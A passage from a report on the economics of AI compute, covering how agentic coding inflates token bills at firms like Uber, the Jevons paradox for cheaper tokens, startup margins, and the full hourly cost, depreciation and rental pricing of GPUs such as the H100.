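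In *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, Medisetty (2026) divides the same bill into six factors for the ride company Uber, whose engineers write most of their code with AI agents. The number of tasks is users times sessions per user. The number of tokens per task is turns per session times requests per turn times tokens per request. The last factor is the price per token. Uber wants the number of tasks to grow, so its engineers look for savings in the other four factors.

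### What makes a task use more tokens

Reasoning models write text before they answer, and providers bill it at the same per-token rate as the answer. In late 2026, that rate is five times the prompt rate for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Agents add much more. A model keeps no memory between requests, so at every step the software around it sends the whole conversation again, with every file and search result so far. If each step adds k tokens and the agent takes n steps, then:

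tokens read = k × n(n + 1)/2

An agent that adds 2,000 tokens in each of 50 steps, and rereads all the earlier text each time, reads 2.55 million tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. With 100 steps, it reads 10.1 million, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the reading. At $2 per million prompt tokens, reading for the 50-step task costs $5.10. Caching reduces this to about 74 cents, because providers charge only a tenth of the usual price to reread text they have recently processed.

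Long prompts have the same effect. Uber's agents can use outside tools, such as databases and project trackers, and the model has to read a description of each one. Medisetty found that the descriptions of more than 100 tools added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to every request, whether or not the agent used any of the tools. Over 50 steps, 60,000 extra tokens per request add up to 3 million.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested eight models, running each four times on 500 coding problems. On average, an agent fixing a real program used 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code. *AI Economics is a Design Problem* (2026), an essay by the investment firm ICONIQ, gives a much smaller ratio of 5 to 30 times the tokens of a simple chat exchange. The essay covers office workflows in general, which probably take far fewer steps than repairing a large program.

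The cost of a task is also hard to predict. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites research in which two runs of the same prompt differed 30-fold in token use. One company in an ICONIQ survey budgeted ten cents per run for a workflow, but the cost rose above $1.50 as the agents retried and corrected themselves.

### Why customers move to dearer models

Falling prices for old models don't help customers who keep moving to better ones, as Demirer and colleagues found they did.

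Choosing a more expensive model can be sensible. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time, while a better one costs $2 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Each success then costs an average of $2.50 with the cheap model and $2.22 with the better one. If someone also spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs per success rise to $15 and $7.78.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable at twice the price of its previous most expensive model, according to *Ballooning AI costs have Canadian startups weighing alternatives* (Riehl, 2026). ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey of about 300 executives whose companies build AI products, found that the share of companies using Anthropic's models rose from 51 to 81 percent over the six months to mid-2026. These figures don't measure spending, but they don't suggest that high prices drove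 many companies away.

Habit and fashion also played a part. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) describes teams that don't know which model suits a task, so they default to the most powerful one and give it as much text as it will accept. Employees at Meta used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days while competing on an internal leaderboard, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". At an average of $1 per million, those tokens would have cost about $74 million. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to produce tokens, as saying that something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use $250,000 worth of tokens.

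### The Jevons paradox

In the 1860s, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on Bitcoin mining, attributes this to two opposing effects. A more efficient engine needs less coal to make a yard of cloth, but it also makes cloth cheaper, so people buy more of it and factories run more engines. Coal use rises if the second effect is larger.

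Economists measure the response of buyers by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) proves that total spending rises as the price falls only if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity has a constant value ε and the price falls to a tenth, then:

new spending = old spending × 10^(ε − 1)

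If the token price falls to a tenth, spending falls by about two thirds with an elasticity of 0.5 and roughly triples with an elasticity of 1.5. In the email example, token use grew 60-fold when the price fell by that much, which implies an elasticity of about 1.8 if the lower price caused all of the growth.

Demand for tokens will probably grow strongly as they get cheaper. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a lower price brings in work that wasn't worth doing before. A company won't spend $1 on an automatic check that saves it 50 cents, but it will run thousands of them a day at 10 cents each. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that cheaper tokens also increase demand for longer reasoning on each task.

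An August article in Fortune (2026) cites figures from the consulting firm Bain showing that token costs halved from December 2024 to 2025, while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450 percent, to 5.5 times the earlier level. Spending would therefore have risen to about 2.75 times its earlier level. These figures imply a price elasticity of demand of about 2.5, which is probably too high, because companies were also upgrading their AI tools, and a better tool attracts more use even if its price stays the same.

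The paradox doesn't always hold. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using models to evaluate work, lists cases in which cheaper AI might not lead to much more use. A company may have little extra work to give a model, or checking the output may cost much more than the tokens.

Suppose reviewing a contract takes $1 of tokens and $19 of a lawyer's time. If the token price halves, the review becomes only 2.5 percent cheaper. Even if the elasticity of demand for reviews is 2, the company orders just 5 percent more of them, and its token bill falls by almost half.

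### Tokens or GPUs, training or serving

A startup that rents GPUs pays by the hour rather than by the token, so using more tokens per task raises its bill only once the GPUs are at capacity. Eight H100s at $2.60 an hour each cost about $15,200 a month. Rents rose in 2026, and at $4 an hour the same GPUs would cost about $23,400. A fall in the market price of tokens doesn't lower this startup's bill, and may force it to lower its own prices.

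Most startups that build on AI buy at least some of their tokens. In the mid-2026 ICONIQ survey, according to SaaStr (2026), a site for founders of business-software companies, 80 percent of companies used models licensed from developers such as OpenAI, 40 percent used open models, and 37 percent used their own. Many used more than one kind. The survey doesn't show how many rented GPUs, because a company can also buy an open model's tokens from a host.

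Startups also buy compute for different purposes. Training a model is usually a research expense. Serving customers is a cost of sales, so it reduces the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the product. Coding tools for the startup's own staff are a third expense, and they can grow even if the startup has no customers.

A company's gross margin can look healthy while its total compute bill exceeds its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had a gross margin of 40 percent in 2025 but spent $2.3 billion more on compute than it earned in revenue.

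### How much startups spend

People worried about AI companies' compute bills before ChatGPT. Casado and Bornstein (2020) wrote in *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)*, for Andreessen Horowitz, that AI companies often spent 25 percent or more of their revenue on cloud computing and often had gross margins of 50 to 60 percent, compared with 60 to 80 percent or more for ordinary software companies. Casado and Bornstein based the margin figures on interviews with several founders and called the pattern anecdotal. At the time, many AI startups trained their own models and often retrained them for each customer.

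In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz said that many companies were spending more than 80 percent of their total funding on compute. This figure is a share of funding rather than revenue, and a startup that trains a large model can spend most of its funding on GPUs before it sells anything. The figure is therefore weak evidence about startups that buy tokens to serve paying customers.

A more recent chart from ICONIQ shows inference as 23 percent of the total cost of AI products, which also includes salaries and cloud infrastructure. SaaStr, describing this chart, mistakenly advised founders to treat 23 percent of revenue as the baseline for inference spending. For a startup with $1 million in revenue, 23 percent of AI product costs is 46 percent of revenue if those costs are $2 million, and 11.5 percent if they are $500,000.

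The 23 percent comes from a December 2025 survey of about 300 executives, mostly at U.S. companies with less than $100 million in revenue, according to Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026). Inference made up 20 percent of costs for products that hadn't launched and 23 percent for products that were growing quickly. SaaStr concluded that inference doesn't get cheaper with scale. But the survey compared different products at different stages, and talent's share of costs fell from 32 to 26 percent, so inference's share could have risen without any increase in inference spending.

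In ICONIQ's mid-2026 survey, companies' spending on their staff's use of AI was 11 percent of revenue in 2025 and was projected to be 16 percent in 2026, including indirect costs. Of the companies with 50 or fewer employees, 30 percent spent at least $50,000 a month on tokens for internal use, or at least $1,000 a month per employee.

These companies all build AI products, and most businesses spend far less. Stories about enormous AI bills come mostly from the companies that spend the most. ICONIQ also quotes data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Monthly AI spending per employee is roughly $7,500 among the top 1 percent of companies, $630 among the top 10 percent, and $12 at the median company.

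Riehl's report on Canadian startups, for the news site BetaKit, describes a June 2026 panel in Ottawa. Aydin Mirzaee, the chief executive of Fellow, said there that his company was paying Anthropic seven figures a year. Half of his team used the coding tool Cursor, on which a developer could easily spend up to $2,000 a month. Forty developers spending that much would cost $960,000 a year. Vanessa Galarneau, the finance chief of Pluvo, expected prices to rise again, but Anthropic has since cut the price of its best model by a fifth. The panel had only five companies, and its speakers were describing their own bills, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

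### Budgets that ran out early

Uber is much larger than a startup, but it has published the most detail about its AI bill. By April, it had spent its entire 2026 budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*). An Uber engineer quoted in ShiftMag's *How Uber Engineers Use AI Agents* said the company's AI costs had risen at least sixfold since 2024.

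Companies set their 2026 budgets before agents became common, so overruns are partly forecasting errors. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, made a more serious complaint when he said that he couldn't yet see a link between higher AI spending and successful new features.

Other cases are more extreme and less certain. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, mentions an employee who spent over $150,000 on tokens in a month and an unnamed company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a month.

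Uber then kept its total spending roughly stable from April 2026 onwards, even though weekly users grew sevenfold and weekly requests to agents grew 9.4-fold between February and August. The headline of Mills (2026), *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, overstates this, because Medisetty's chart shows higher spending in August than in February. With the model held constant, the cost per thousand requests fell 34 percent from its peak. That saving alone would let requests grow by only about half without raising spending, so any further growth since April must have relied on cheaper models.

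### Do rising bills only reflect growth?

A rising token bill isn't a problem for a startup whose revenue grows as fast. In the ICONIQ survey, AI products were on course to grow from 32 percent of companies' revenue in 2025 to 42 percent in 2026, and two thirds of the companies reported that the economics of each query had improved. Growth therefore explains part of the rise in bills for startups that sell AI products. It doesn't explain higher spending on tools for their own staff, which startups have to justify through higher productivity.

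Gross margins on AI products have also improved:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) | 2027 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI products | 41% | 45% | 53% | 59% |
| Applications only, in the December 2025 survey | 33% | 38% | 45% | – |

The figures for 2026 and 2027 are executives' forecasts for their own companies, and those executives have reason to be optimistic. ICONIQ also surveys a new group of respondents each time, so some of the change may come from who answered. Even so, a 45 percent gross margin in 2025 means that the direct costs of AI products, including inference, were 55 percent of revenue. Upstarts Media puts the gross margin of the best software startups above 80 percent.

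The projected gross margin of 53 percent is within the 50 to 60 percent range that Casado and Bornstein reported in 2020. The companies are different, but after six years of falling compute prices, AI startups still don't have the margins of software companies. They seem to have used much of the savings to offer more capable products.

### Ways of containing the bill

Many companies now send routine work to cheap models and save the expensive ones for hard problems. At Uber, the main model plans a task and passes the parts to cheaper models by default. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, said publicly that it had halved its AI spending while its token use kept growing, partly by using open models. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are plausible because prices differ so much between models. Some savings are temporary. Mirzaee and another founder on the Ottawa panel had switched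 models to use promotions or credits, which eventually run out.

A company can also use fewer tokens for the same work. Medisetty tested a request for 50 rows of a large database table. The agent used 1.4 million tokens when the model handled every step and read the full result, and 900 when the model wrote a short script that returned only a summary. At $2 per million tokens, the cost fell from $2.86 to about a fifth of a cent. On small queries, the script saved 55 to 71 percent.

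Caching requires some care because storing text costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal prompt price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. Suppose an engineer sends five messages in a conversation of 100,000 tokens, with ten minutes between them. With five-minute storage, the provider stores the conversation again each time, for the price of 625,000 normal prompt tokens in total. With one-hour storage, the total is 240,000. If the messages were only two minutes apart, five-minute storage would be cheaper, at 165,000.

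Companies can cap what their employees use. In June, Uber set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee. By August, it had spending tiers that a manager could raise, with alerts as employees approached their expected spending. Uber also shortens conversations automatically at 400,000 tokens and sets the model's reasoning effort to medium by default. A cap reliably limits the bill, but as ICONIQ points out, it applies to useful work and waste alike.

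A trial run can make a budget more accurate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that using a single eleven-cent run to predict spending on a new coding task gave a typical error of 36 percent, compared with 161 percent without a trial. The experiment used a standard set of software bugs, so the error could be larger for other kinds of work.

A startup can pass its token costs on to its customers. With a flat subscription of $20 a month, it makes money on a customer who uses $2 of tokens but loses money on one who uses $60, and agents make heavy users more common. Stanciuc reports that GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its Copilot coding assistant because agents were using more than its prices covered. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had moved from flat fees towards charging for use.

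ICONIQ found that the share of companies charging by consumption rose from 35 to 42 percent in six months, while the share charging by outcome, such as a resolved support request, rose from 18 to 23 percent. Among those charging by consumption, 84 percent passed on at least some of their token costs. Passing on these costs protects a startup's margin from heavy users, but customers who see a charge for every task may send fewer tasks. Startups with heavy, steady traffic can also buy their own GPUs, but this pays off only under certain conditions.

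## What does an hour on an owned GPU cost?

A company that buys GPUs pays most of the cost up front, so the cost of an hour depends on how many hours of useful work the machine does before the company retires it. On the example server, which has eight H100s, a GPU-hour can cost less than $1 or more than $8, depending on how long the server lasts, how busy it is and which expenses the owner counts.

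### Purchase price and electricity

The simplest formula, from *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, has two terms:

hourly cost = purchase price ÷ hours of life + power draw × price of electricity

A GPU-hour on the example server costs $2.62 with the two-year life used so far, which is a cautious assumption. If the server runs constantly, a GPU-hour costs $1.79 over a three-year life, $1.37 over four years, and $0.96 over six. Electricity stays at 12.5 cents per GPU-hour, while the other hourly costs fall. The DeepSeek tokens that cost 26 cents per million with a two-year life would cost less than 10 cents with a six-year one.

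### The expenses this leaves out

The formula in *Beyond Benchmarks* adds cooling, repairs and idle time:

hourly cost = P ÷ (Y × 8,760 × u) + kW × PUE × E + P × m ÷ 8,760

P is the purchase price, Y the years of life, u the utilisation, kW the power draw, E the price of electricity and m yearly maintenance as a share of the purchase price, which the paper sets at 3 percent. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the electricity a data centre uses for each unit that reaches the computers. For an A800 that costs 120,000 yuan and runs constantly for three years, the formula gives 64 cents an hour for depreciation, 8 cents for power and 6 cents for maintenance. The total of 78 cents covers the chip but not the server, the network or staff.

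For the example server, a PUE of 1.3 adds 4 cents per GPU-hour and maintenance adds 15. The network that links servers together costs more. Cottier and colleagues put it at 23 percent of the price of the servers, or $80,500 for this one.

The cost of capital is larger still. If r is its yearly rate and n the number of years, the yearly payment that recovers the price with interest is the same as on a mortgage:

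yearly payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that neoclouds with long contracts usually lock in a yearly return in the teens, so 15 percent is a reasonable rate for them. A hyperscaler can raise money more cheaply, and at 8 percent this item would be roughly half as large. The table shows the cost per hour for a GPU in constant use. Totals may differ by a cent because of rounding.

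| Item | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server and electricity | $2.62 | $1.79 | $1.37 | $0.96 |
| Cooling and other overhead | $0.04 | $0.04 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Maintenance | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Network | $0.57 | $0.38 | $0.29 | $0.19 |
| Cost of capital at 15 percent | $0.71 | $0.64 | $0.62 | $0.60 |
| Total | $4.09 | $3.00 | $2.46 | $1.94 |

The omitted items add more than half to the hourly cost over a two-year life and double it over a six-year life. The hourly cost of capital barely falls with a longer life, because the owner's money is tied up for longer too. The simple figure of $2.62 is a fair estimate of the full cost for a server that lasts a little under four years, because the shorter life it assumes roughly makes up for the omitted items.

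Space and staff are harder to price because they depend on the operator. Suppose a data centre costs $100,000 to build for each server it houses. Spread over 15 years, that adds about 10 cents per GPU-hour before interest, and over 25 years about 6 cents. In July, Microsoft moved from 15 years to 25 for its data-centre buildings, Fortune (2026) reported. An engineer who costs $200,000 a year and looks after 100 servers adds about 3 cents. If the engineer looks after only one server, the cost is $2.85 per GPU-hour, more than the server itself.

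### Idle hours

All these figures assume that the GPU works every hour of the year. If it works only half the time, the owner still pays the same for the hardware, network and capital, so the full cost of each useful hour doubles, from $3.00 to about $6 with a three-year life and from $1.94 to almost $3.90 with a six-year life. If an idle server used no electricity, each useful hour would cost 16 cents less.

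*Beyond Benchmarks* is inconsistent about how to adjust hourly cost for utilisation. Its formula divides only the depreciation by utilisation, but its note divides the whole hourly cost. The note is more accurate, because a maintenance contract costs the same whether or not the machine is busy. By the note's method, the A800 costs about $1.13 per useful hour at 70 percent utilisation.

Ignoring interest, a server used half the time for six years costs about as much per useful hour as one used constantly for three. An owner who expects quiet periods therefore has to keep the server longer to reach the same hourly cost, which increases the risk that newer chips will make it obsolete first.

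### What servers cost in 2026

The $350,000 price comes from Yuan and Long, who argue for a rival chip and had no reason to understate it. The Financial Times put the usual US price of a server with eight B300s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, at about $400,000 in June 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *#B300 新聞*, a Taiwanese news page. By comparison, $350,000 looks somewhat high for the older chip.

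Prices have since risen. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported in late November that B300 servers cost up to $3.4 million in China, five to six times the US price. If that ratio applies to the most expensive servers, the US price is now about $570,000 to $680,000. The comparison with June is rough because the servers may not be identical.

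Memory prices are the main reason for the rise. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year before. Server makers raised prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result. By November, some makers were raising prices by up to 45 percent months after customers had signed contracts (Ferreira, 2026, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*). With a 45 percent increase, the example server would cost $507,500, and a GPU-hour over four years would cost $1.94 instead of $1.37, counting only the server and electricity.

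Nvidia's largest customers have learned that the prices of many servers shipping from early 2027 will rise further, by over 15 percent, as The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reports. On a $350,000 server, 15 percent adds 37 cents per GPU-hour if spread over two years, or 12 cents over six. Nvidia could absorb the increase, since it keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs, but it is passing it on.

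Memory will matter even more for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that the parts in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs cost $7.8 million, including about $2 million for memory. Over four years of constant use, the memory alone would cost 79 cents per GPU-hour.

Chinese prices reflect export controls more than memory costs. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* that a B300 server there cost about $1 million in April, nearly double its earlier price, because a crackdown on smuggling had cut supply. At $3.4 million, the hardware costs about $8 per GPU-hour even when spread over six years.

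### How long the hardware keeps working

A GPU's physical life lasts until it breaks. Its accounting life is the depreciation period its owner chooses. Its economic life lasts as long as running it makes more money than replacing it or switching it off.

Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Zeoli (2026) in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies retired the K80 after about seven. The chips still worked in every case. These records don't support the claim by Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, that data centres run through GPUs in one to three years because of constant use, heat and poor maintenance. These ages count from launch, though, so cards that the clouds bought later had shorter working lives.

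People who expect GPUs to fail early often quote a failure rate of 9 percent a year, which comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted that training 220 times in 54 days. But most memory errors need only a restart, and Zeoli argues that the number of cards an operator has to replace is the better measure. Delta, an academic computing cluster in the US, replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s per year. Those rates are based on only four replaced A100s and two replaced H100s, so the true rates could easily be two or three times as high. Even if an operator had to replace 2 percent of its cards each year, the new cards would cost less than the 3 percent maintenance allowance in the table.

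### How long companies assume in their accounts

Large cloud companies used to depreciate servers over three or four years and now use five or six. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the current figures from their annual reports, which don't list GPUs separately from other servers.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some equipment | Cut some equipment from six to five in 2025 |
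| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Extended most equipment to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Extended from five in 2023 |

Amazon said it made the cut because technology was developing faster, especially in AI. The cut added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025. Meta's extension took effect on the same day and reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion.

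In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of stretching these lives to inflate their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. For the example server, assuming six years instead of three cuts the reported cost of a GPU-hour by 83 cents. It was plausible that six years was too long. Blackwell chips produce tokens much more cheaply than the H100, so most observers expected H100 rents to fall steeply once Blackwell servers arrived in large numbers.

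Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, defends the companies. Under accounting rules, a machine's useful life is how long a particular company plans to use it, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same server. Errors also become visible eventually, as when Amazon took about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

Cooper also points out that a company that sells its servers after three years should depreciate only the part of the price it won't recover. At the 28 percent yearly loss of value that Cottier and colleagues assumed, the example server would be worth about $131,000 after three years. An owner who sold it then would have paid $1.17 per GPU-hour for hardware and electricity instead of $1.79, which reduces the gap with the six-year figure of $0.96 from 83 cents to 21 cents.

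*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. CoreWeave's lenders agreed to spread the servers' cost over six years and assumed no resale value. Because the lenders have their own money at stake, their agreement is better evidence for a six-year useful life than CoreWeave's own accounts.

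Cooper's main worry is that US rules let companies depreciate a whole system over one life, even if its parts last for different periods. Suppose $280,000 of the example server's price is for GPUs that last four years and $70,000 is for parts that last eight. Depreciating them separately would cost $78,750 a year for the first four years, while depreciating the whole server over six years would cost $58,333 a year.

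### What old chips still earn

H100 rents held up, though critics had expected them to collapse. In September 2026, four years after its release, the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up from $2.69 the previous month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져* (정, 2026). SemiAnalysis found customers renewing two- and three-year-old H100 contracts at their original price, in some cases until 2028.

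These rents are far above the cost of keeping an H100 running. Electricity, cooling and maintenance come to about 31 cents per GPU-hour, so the rent would have to fall by about 90 percent before the owner of the example server would do better to switch it off. At $3.28 per GPU-hour and constant use, the owner would recover the purchase price in about 20 months, not counting network costs or interest.

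But a chip can reach the end of its economic life while it still earns good money. The same report put the rent of a B200 at $6.75 an hour. If a data centre has power and space for only one server, replacing eight H100s with eight B200s brings in about $28 more an hour. A new server that costs $400,000 and lasts four years costs about $11 an hour before interest, so the owner would gain by replacing the old one. In 2026 few owners could do this quickly, because new chips were scarce. The shortage has therefore lengthened the economic life of old chips, which could shorten again when the shortage ends. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that B300 rents were already falling in November.

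Resale prices for A100s, which came out in 2020, give a longer record. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that five-year-old A100 servers in China cost up to $82,000 in June 2026, after tripling in price. A new one cost about $200,000, by Cottier and colleagues' figures, so before the increase the old servers were worth roughly $27,000, or 14 percent of the original price. That is close to the 17 percent that a six-year depreciation schedule would leave after five years, but export controls probably kept even the earlier price above what the servers would have fetched elsewhere. Buyers outside China may soon have better evidence, since SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes a new resale market.

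Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that none of this proves the accounts are right. Rents and resale prices swing with shortages, so a price at any one time can be misleadingly high or low. Most of today's H100s are also less than four years old, because companies installed them well after the launch. Nobody has yet seen what one earns in its sixth year.

The six-year life therefore looks more reasonable than it did in 2025, but spreading the cost evenly over those years does not. Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its money early. If the example server loses 28 percent of its value each year, the hardware costs $1.40 per GPU-hour in the first year and 27 cents in the sixth, compared with 83 cents in every year under the usual accounting method.

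## What sets the rental price of a GPU, and why did it rise in 2026?

An owner who keeps the example server busy for four years pays about $2.46 per GPU-hour, counting interest, network and upkeep. Rent for the same chip, an H100, can be well above or below that. A one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and the going rate on Ornn, a trading platform for compute, was $3.28 in September 2026. Rents move this much because the supply of GPUs for rent changes over months, while demand can jump within weeks.

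### Who pays for the last GPU

Suppose providers have 10,000 GPUs to rent and can't add any for six months. One group of customers wants 6,000 of them for work worth at least $5 per GPU-hour, a second wants 3,000 for work worth $3, and a third wants 4,000 for work worth $2. The last thousand GPUs go to the third group, so the rent settles around $2. If the first group then wants 8,000 GPUs, the first two groups together want 11,000, and the rent rises to at least $3. Total demand has grown by about 15 percent and the rent by at least 50 percent, although owners' costs haven't changed.

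Owners' costs matter more when rents are very low or very high. No owner will rent out an H100 for less than the 31 cents an hour it costs to keep running. When rents stay above the full cost of a new server, operators order more servers, although these can take a year or more to arrive.

The rent of an old chip also depends on the rent of a new one. In the LMSYS tests, a GB200 produced 2.7 times as many tokens as an H100. If a GB200 rents for $9.50, an H100 is worth about $3.50 to a customer who only wants tokens. A shortage of new chips therefore raises the rent of old ones. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips turned to the H100. According to SemiAnalysis, the H100 can also be the better value for some training jobs.

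Open models help too, because anyone can run them on whatever chips they can find. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that a customer who runs an open model on fully used rented GPUs pays 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens. Ornn has a commercial interest in an active market for old GPUs, but its range includes the 26 cents calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V3.

### By the hour, by the year and for five years

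SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by the length of the deal. The shortest rentals are on-demand, spot and contracts under three months. Many providers use these to rent out capacity left over from longer deals, although a few companies, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in them. A provider usually leaves its posted on-demand price unchanged for months, then changes it in a sudden step. When demand changes, the share of GPUs in use changes first. The provider raises the price only when its machines are full and it expects them to stay full, and cuts it when too many are idle.

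Nebius, for example, raised its hourly price for an H100 from $2.95 in May 2026 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. The October increase alone was 17 to 21 percent on four Nvidia models. But these rates apply to less of Nebius's business than the headlines suggested.

Contracts in the middle of the market run from three months to about three years, at prices that buyers and sellers negotiate privately and rarely publish. Most large neoclouds want at least a one-year commitment and prefer two or three. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because smaller customers compete for one-year contracts with large buyers who have run out of capacity elsewhere.

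Model companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the four- and five-year deals. They take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, and 50 megawatts is enough for about 24,000 GB300s, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. The tenant often also chooses the network and storage. The neocloud gets predictable income, which helps it borrow. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and sublets the capacity to a model company, because lenders trust the hyperscaler more.

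Renters normally get a lower rate if they commit for longer. In early 2025, renting an H100 cost $2.70 to $3.00 an hour on demand and $1.80 to $2.10 on a one-year contract. In a shortage, the discount can disappear. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that, according to the price-tracking company Silicon Data, some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental because customers were paying extra to be sure of getting GPUs.

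### Why the indices disagree

CF Benchmarks (2026), which published the method for an H100 index in July, noted that no single reference price for renting GPUs was widely established. Several companies are competing to provide one. Ornn's investor a16z crypto writes in *Investing in Ornn* that buyers and sellers negotiate prices deal by deal, and that Ornn builds its index from completed trades rather than list prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* instead uses the prices that providers post on their websites. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines the two approaches. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two further measures from mid-October.

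| Measure | Method | H100 price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | Monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and other market participants, checked against actual deals | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Hourly weighted average of prices from clouds and marketplaces, plus the contract survey; hyperscalers count most | $2.80 (March 2026) |
| Ornn | Completed trades only | $3.28 (early September) |
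| Transaction index in EconoTimes | Completed neocloud rentals; larger rentals count more, and unusual prices count less | $2.74 (mid-October) |
| Advertised rates in EconoTimes | Median of 36 listings from 34 providers | $3.53 (mid-October) |
| Sarı, on-demand | Median for each provider, then the median across providers | $3.92 (November) |

The 79-cent gap in October between the advertised median and the transaction index has ordinary causes. The median gives a tiny provider about as much weight as a large one, while the index gives more weight to the biggest rentals, which usually get discounts. A provider can also advertise a price at which nobody rents. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly because they also cover different periods.

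Sarı found posted H200 prices ranging from $2.09 an hour at the provider Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, so the median depends heavily on which providers the index includes. Customers can't always rent at the posted price. In Sarı's November snapshot, providers confirmed that the GPU was available for only 30 percent of H100 listings and 10 percent of B300 listings. For many of the rest, availability was unknown.

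Even indices of completed trades disagree. The transaction index in EconoTimes had risen 4.6 percent in 30 days, so it must have been about $2.62 in mid-September, a week or so after Ornn's $3.28. The difference may be partly due to timing, because Ornn's price had moved between the mid-$2 range and over $3 within a month. It is also partly because each index covers only some of the trades.

Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reported in May that the owner of the New York Stock Exchange planned futures based on Ornn's index. These contracts pay out according to the index's level on a later date, so investors could use them to bet on rents, and a neocloud could use them to protect itself against a fall in rents.

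According to the Taiwanese news report *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026), S&P Global's Platts service began publishing 16 daily GPU prices on 1 December. Traders already use Platts' assessments of oil and gas prices. The GPU prices cover on-demand and interruptible rental of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. They will matter only if cloud companies and traders start using them in their deals.

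### The H100 since 2023

SemiAnalysis has the longest public record of GPU rental prices. The one-year column below shows the middle half of the prices it collected, for customers who pay about a quarter of the contract in advance.

| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
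| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
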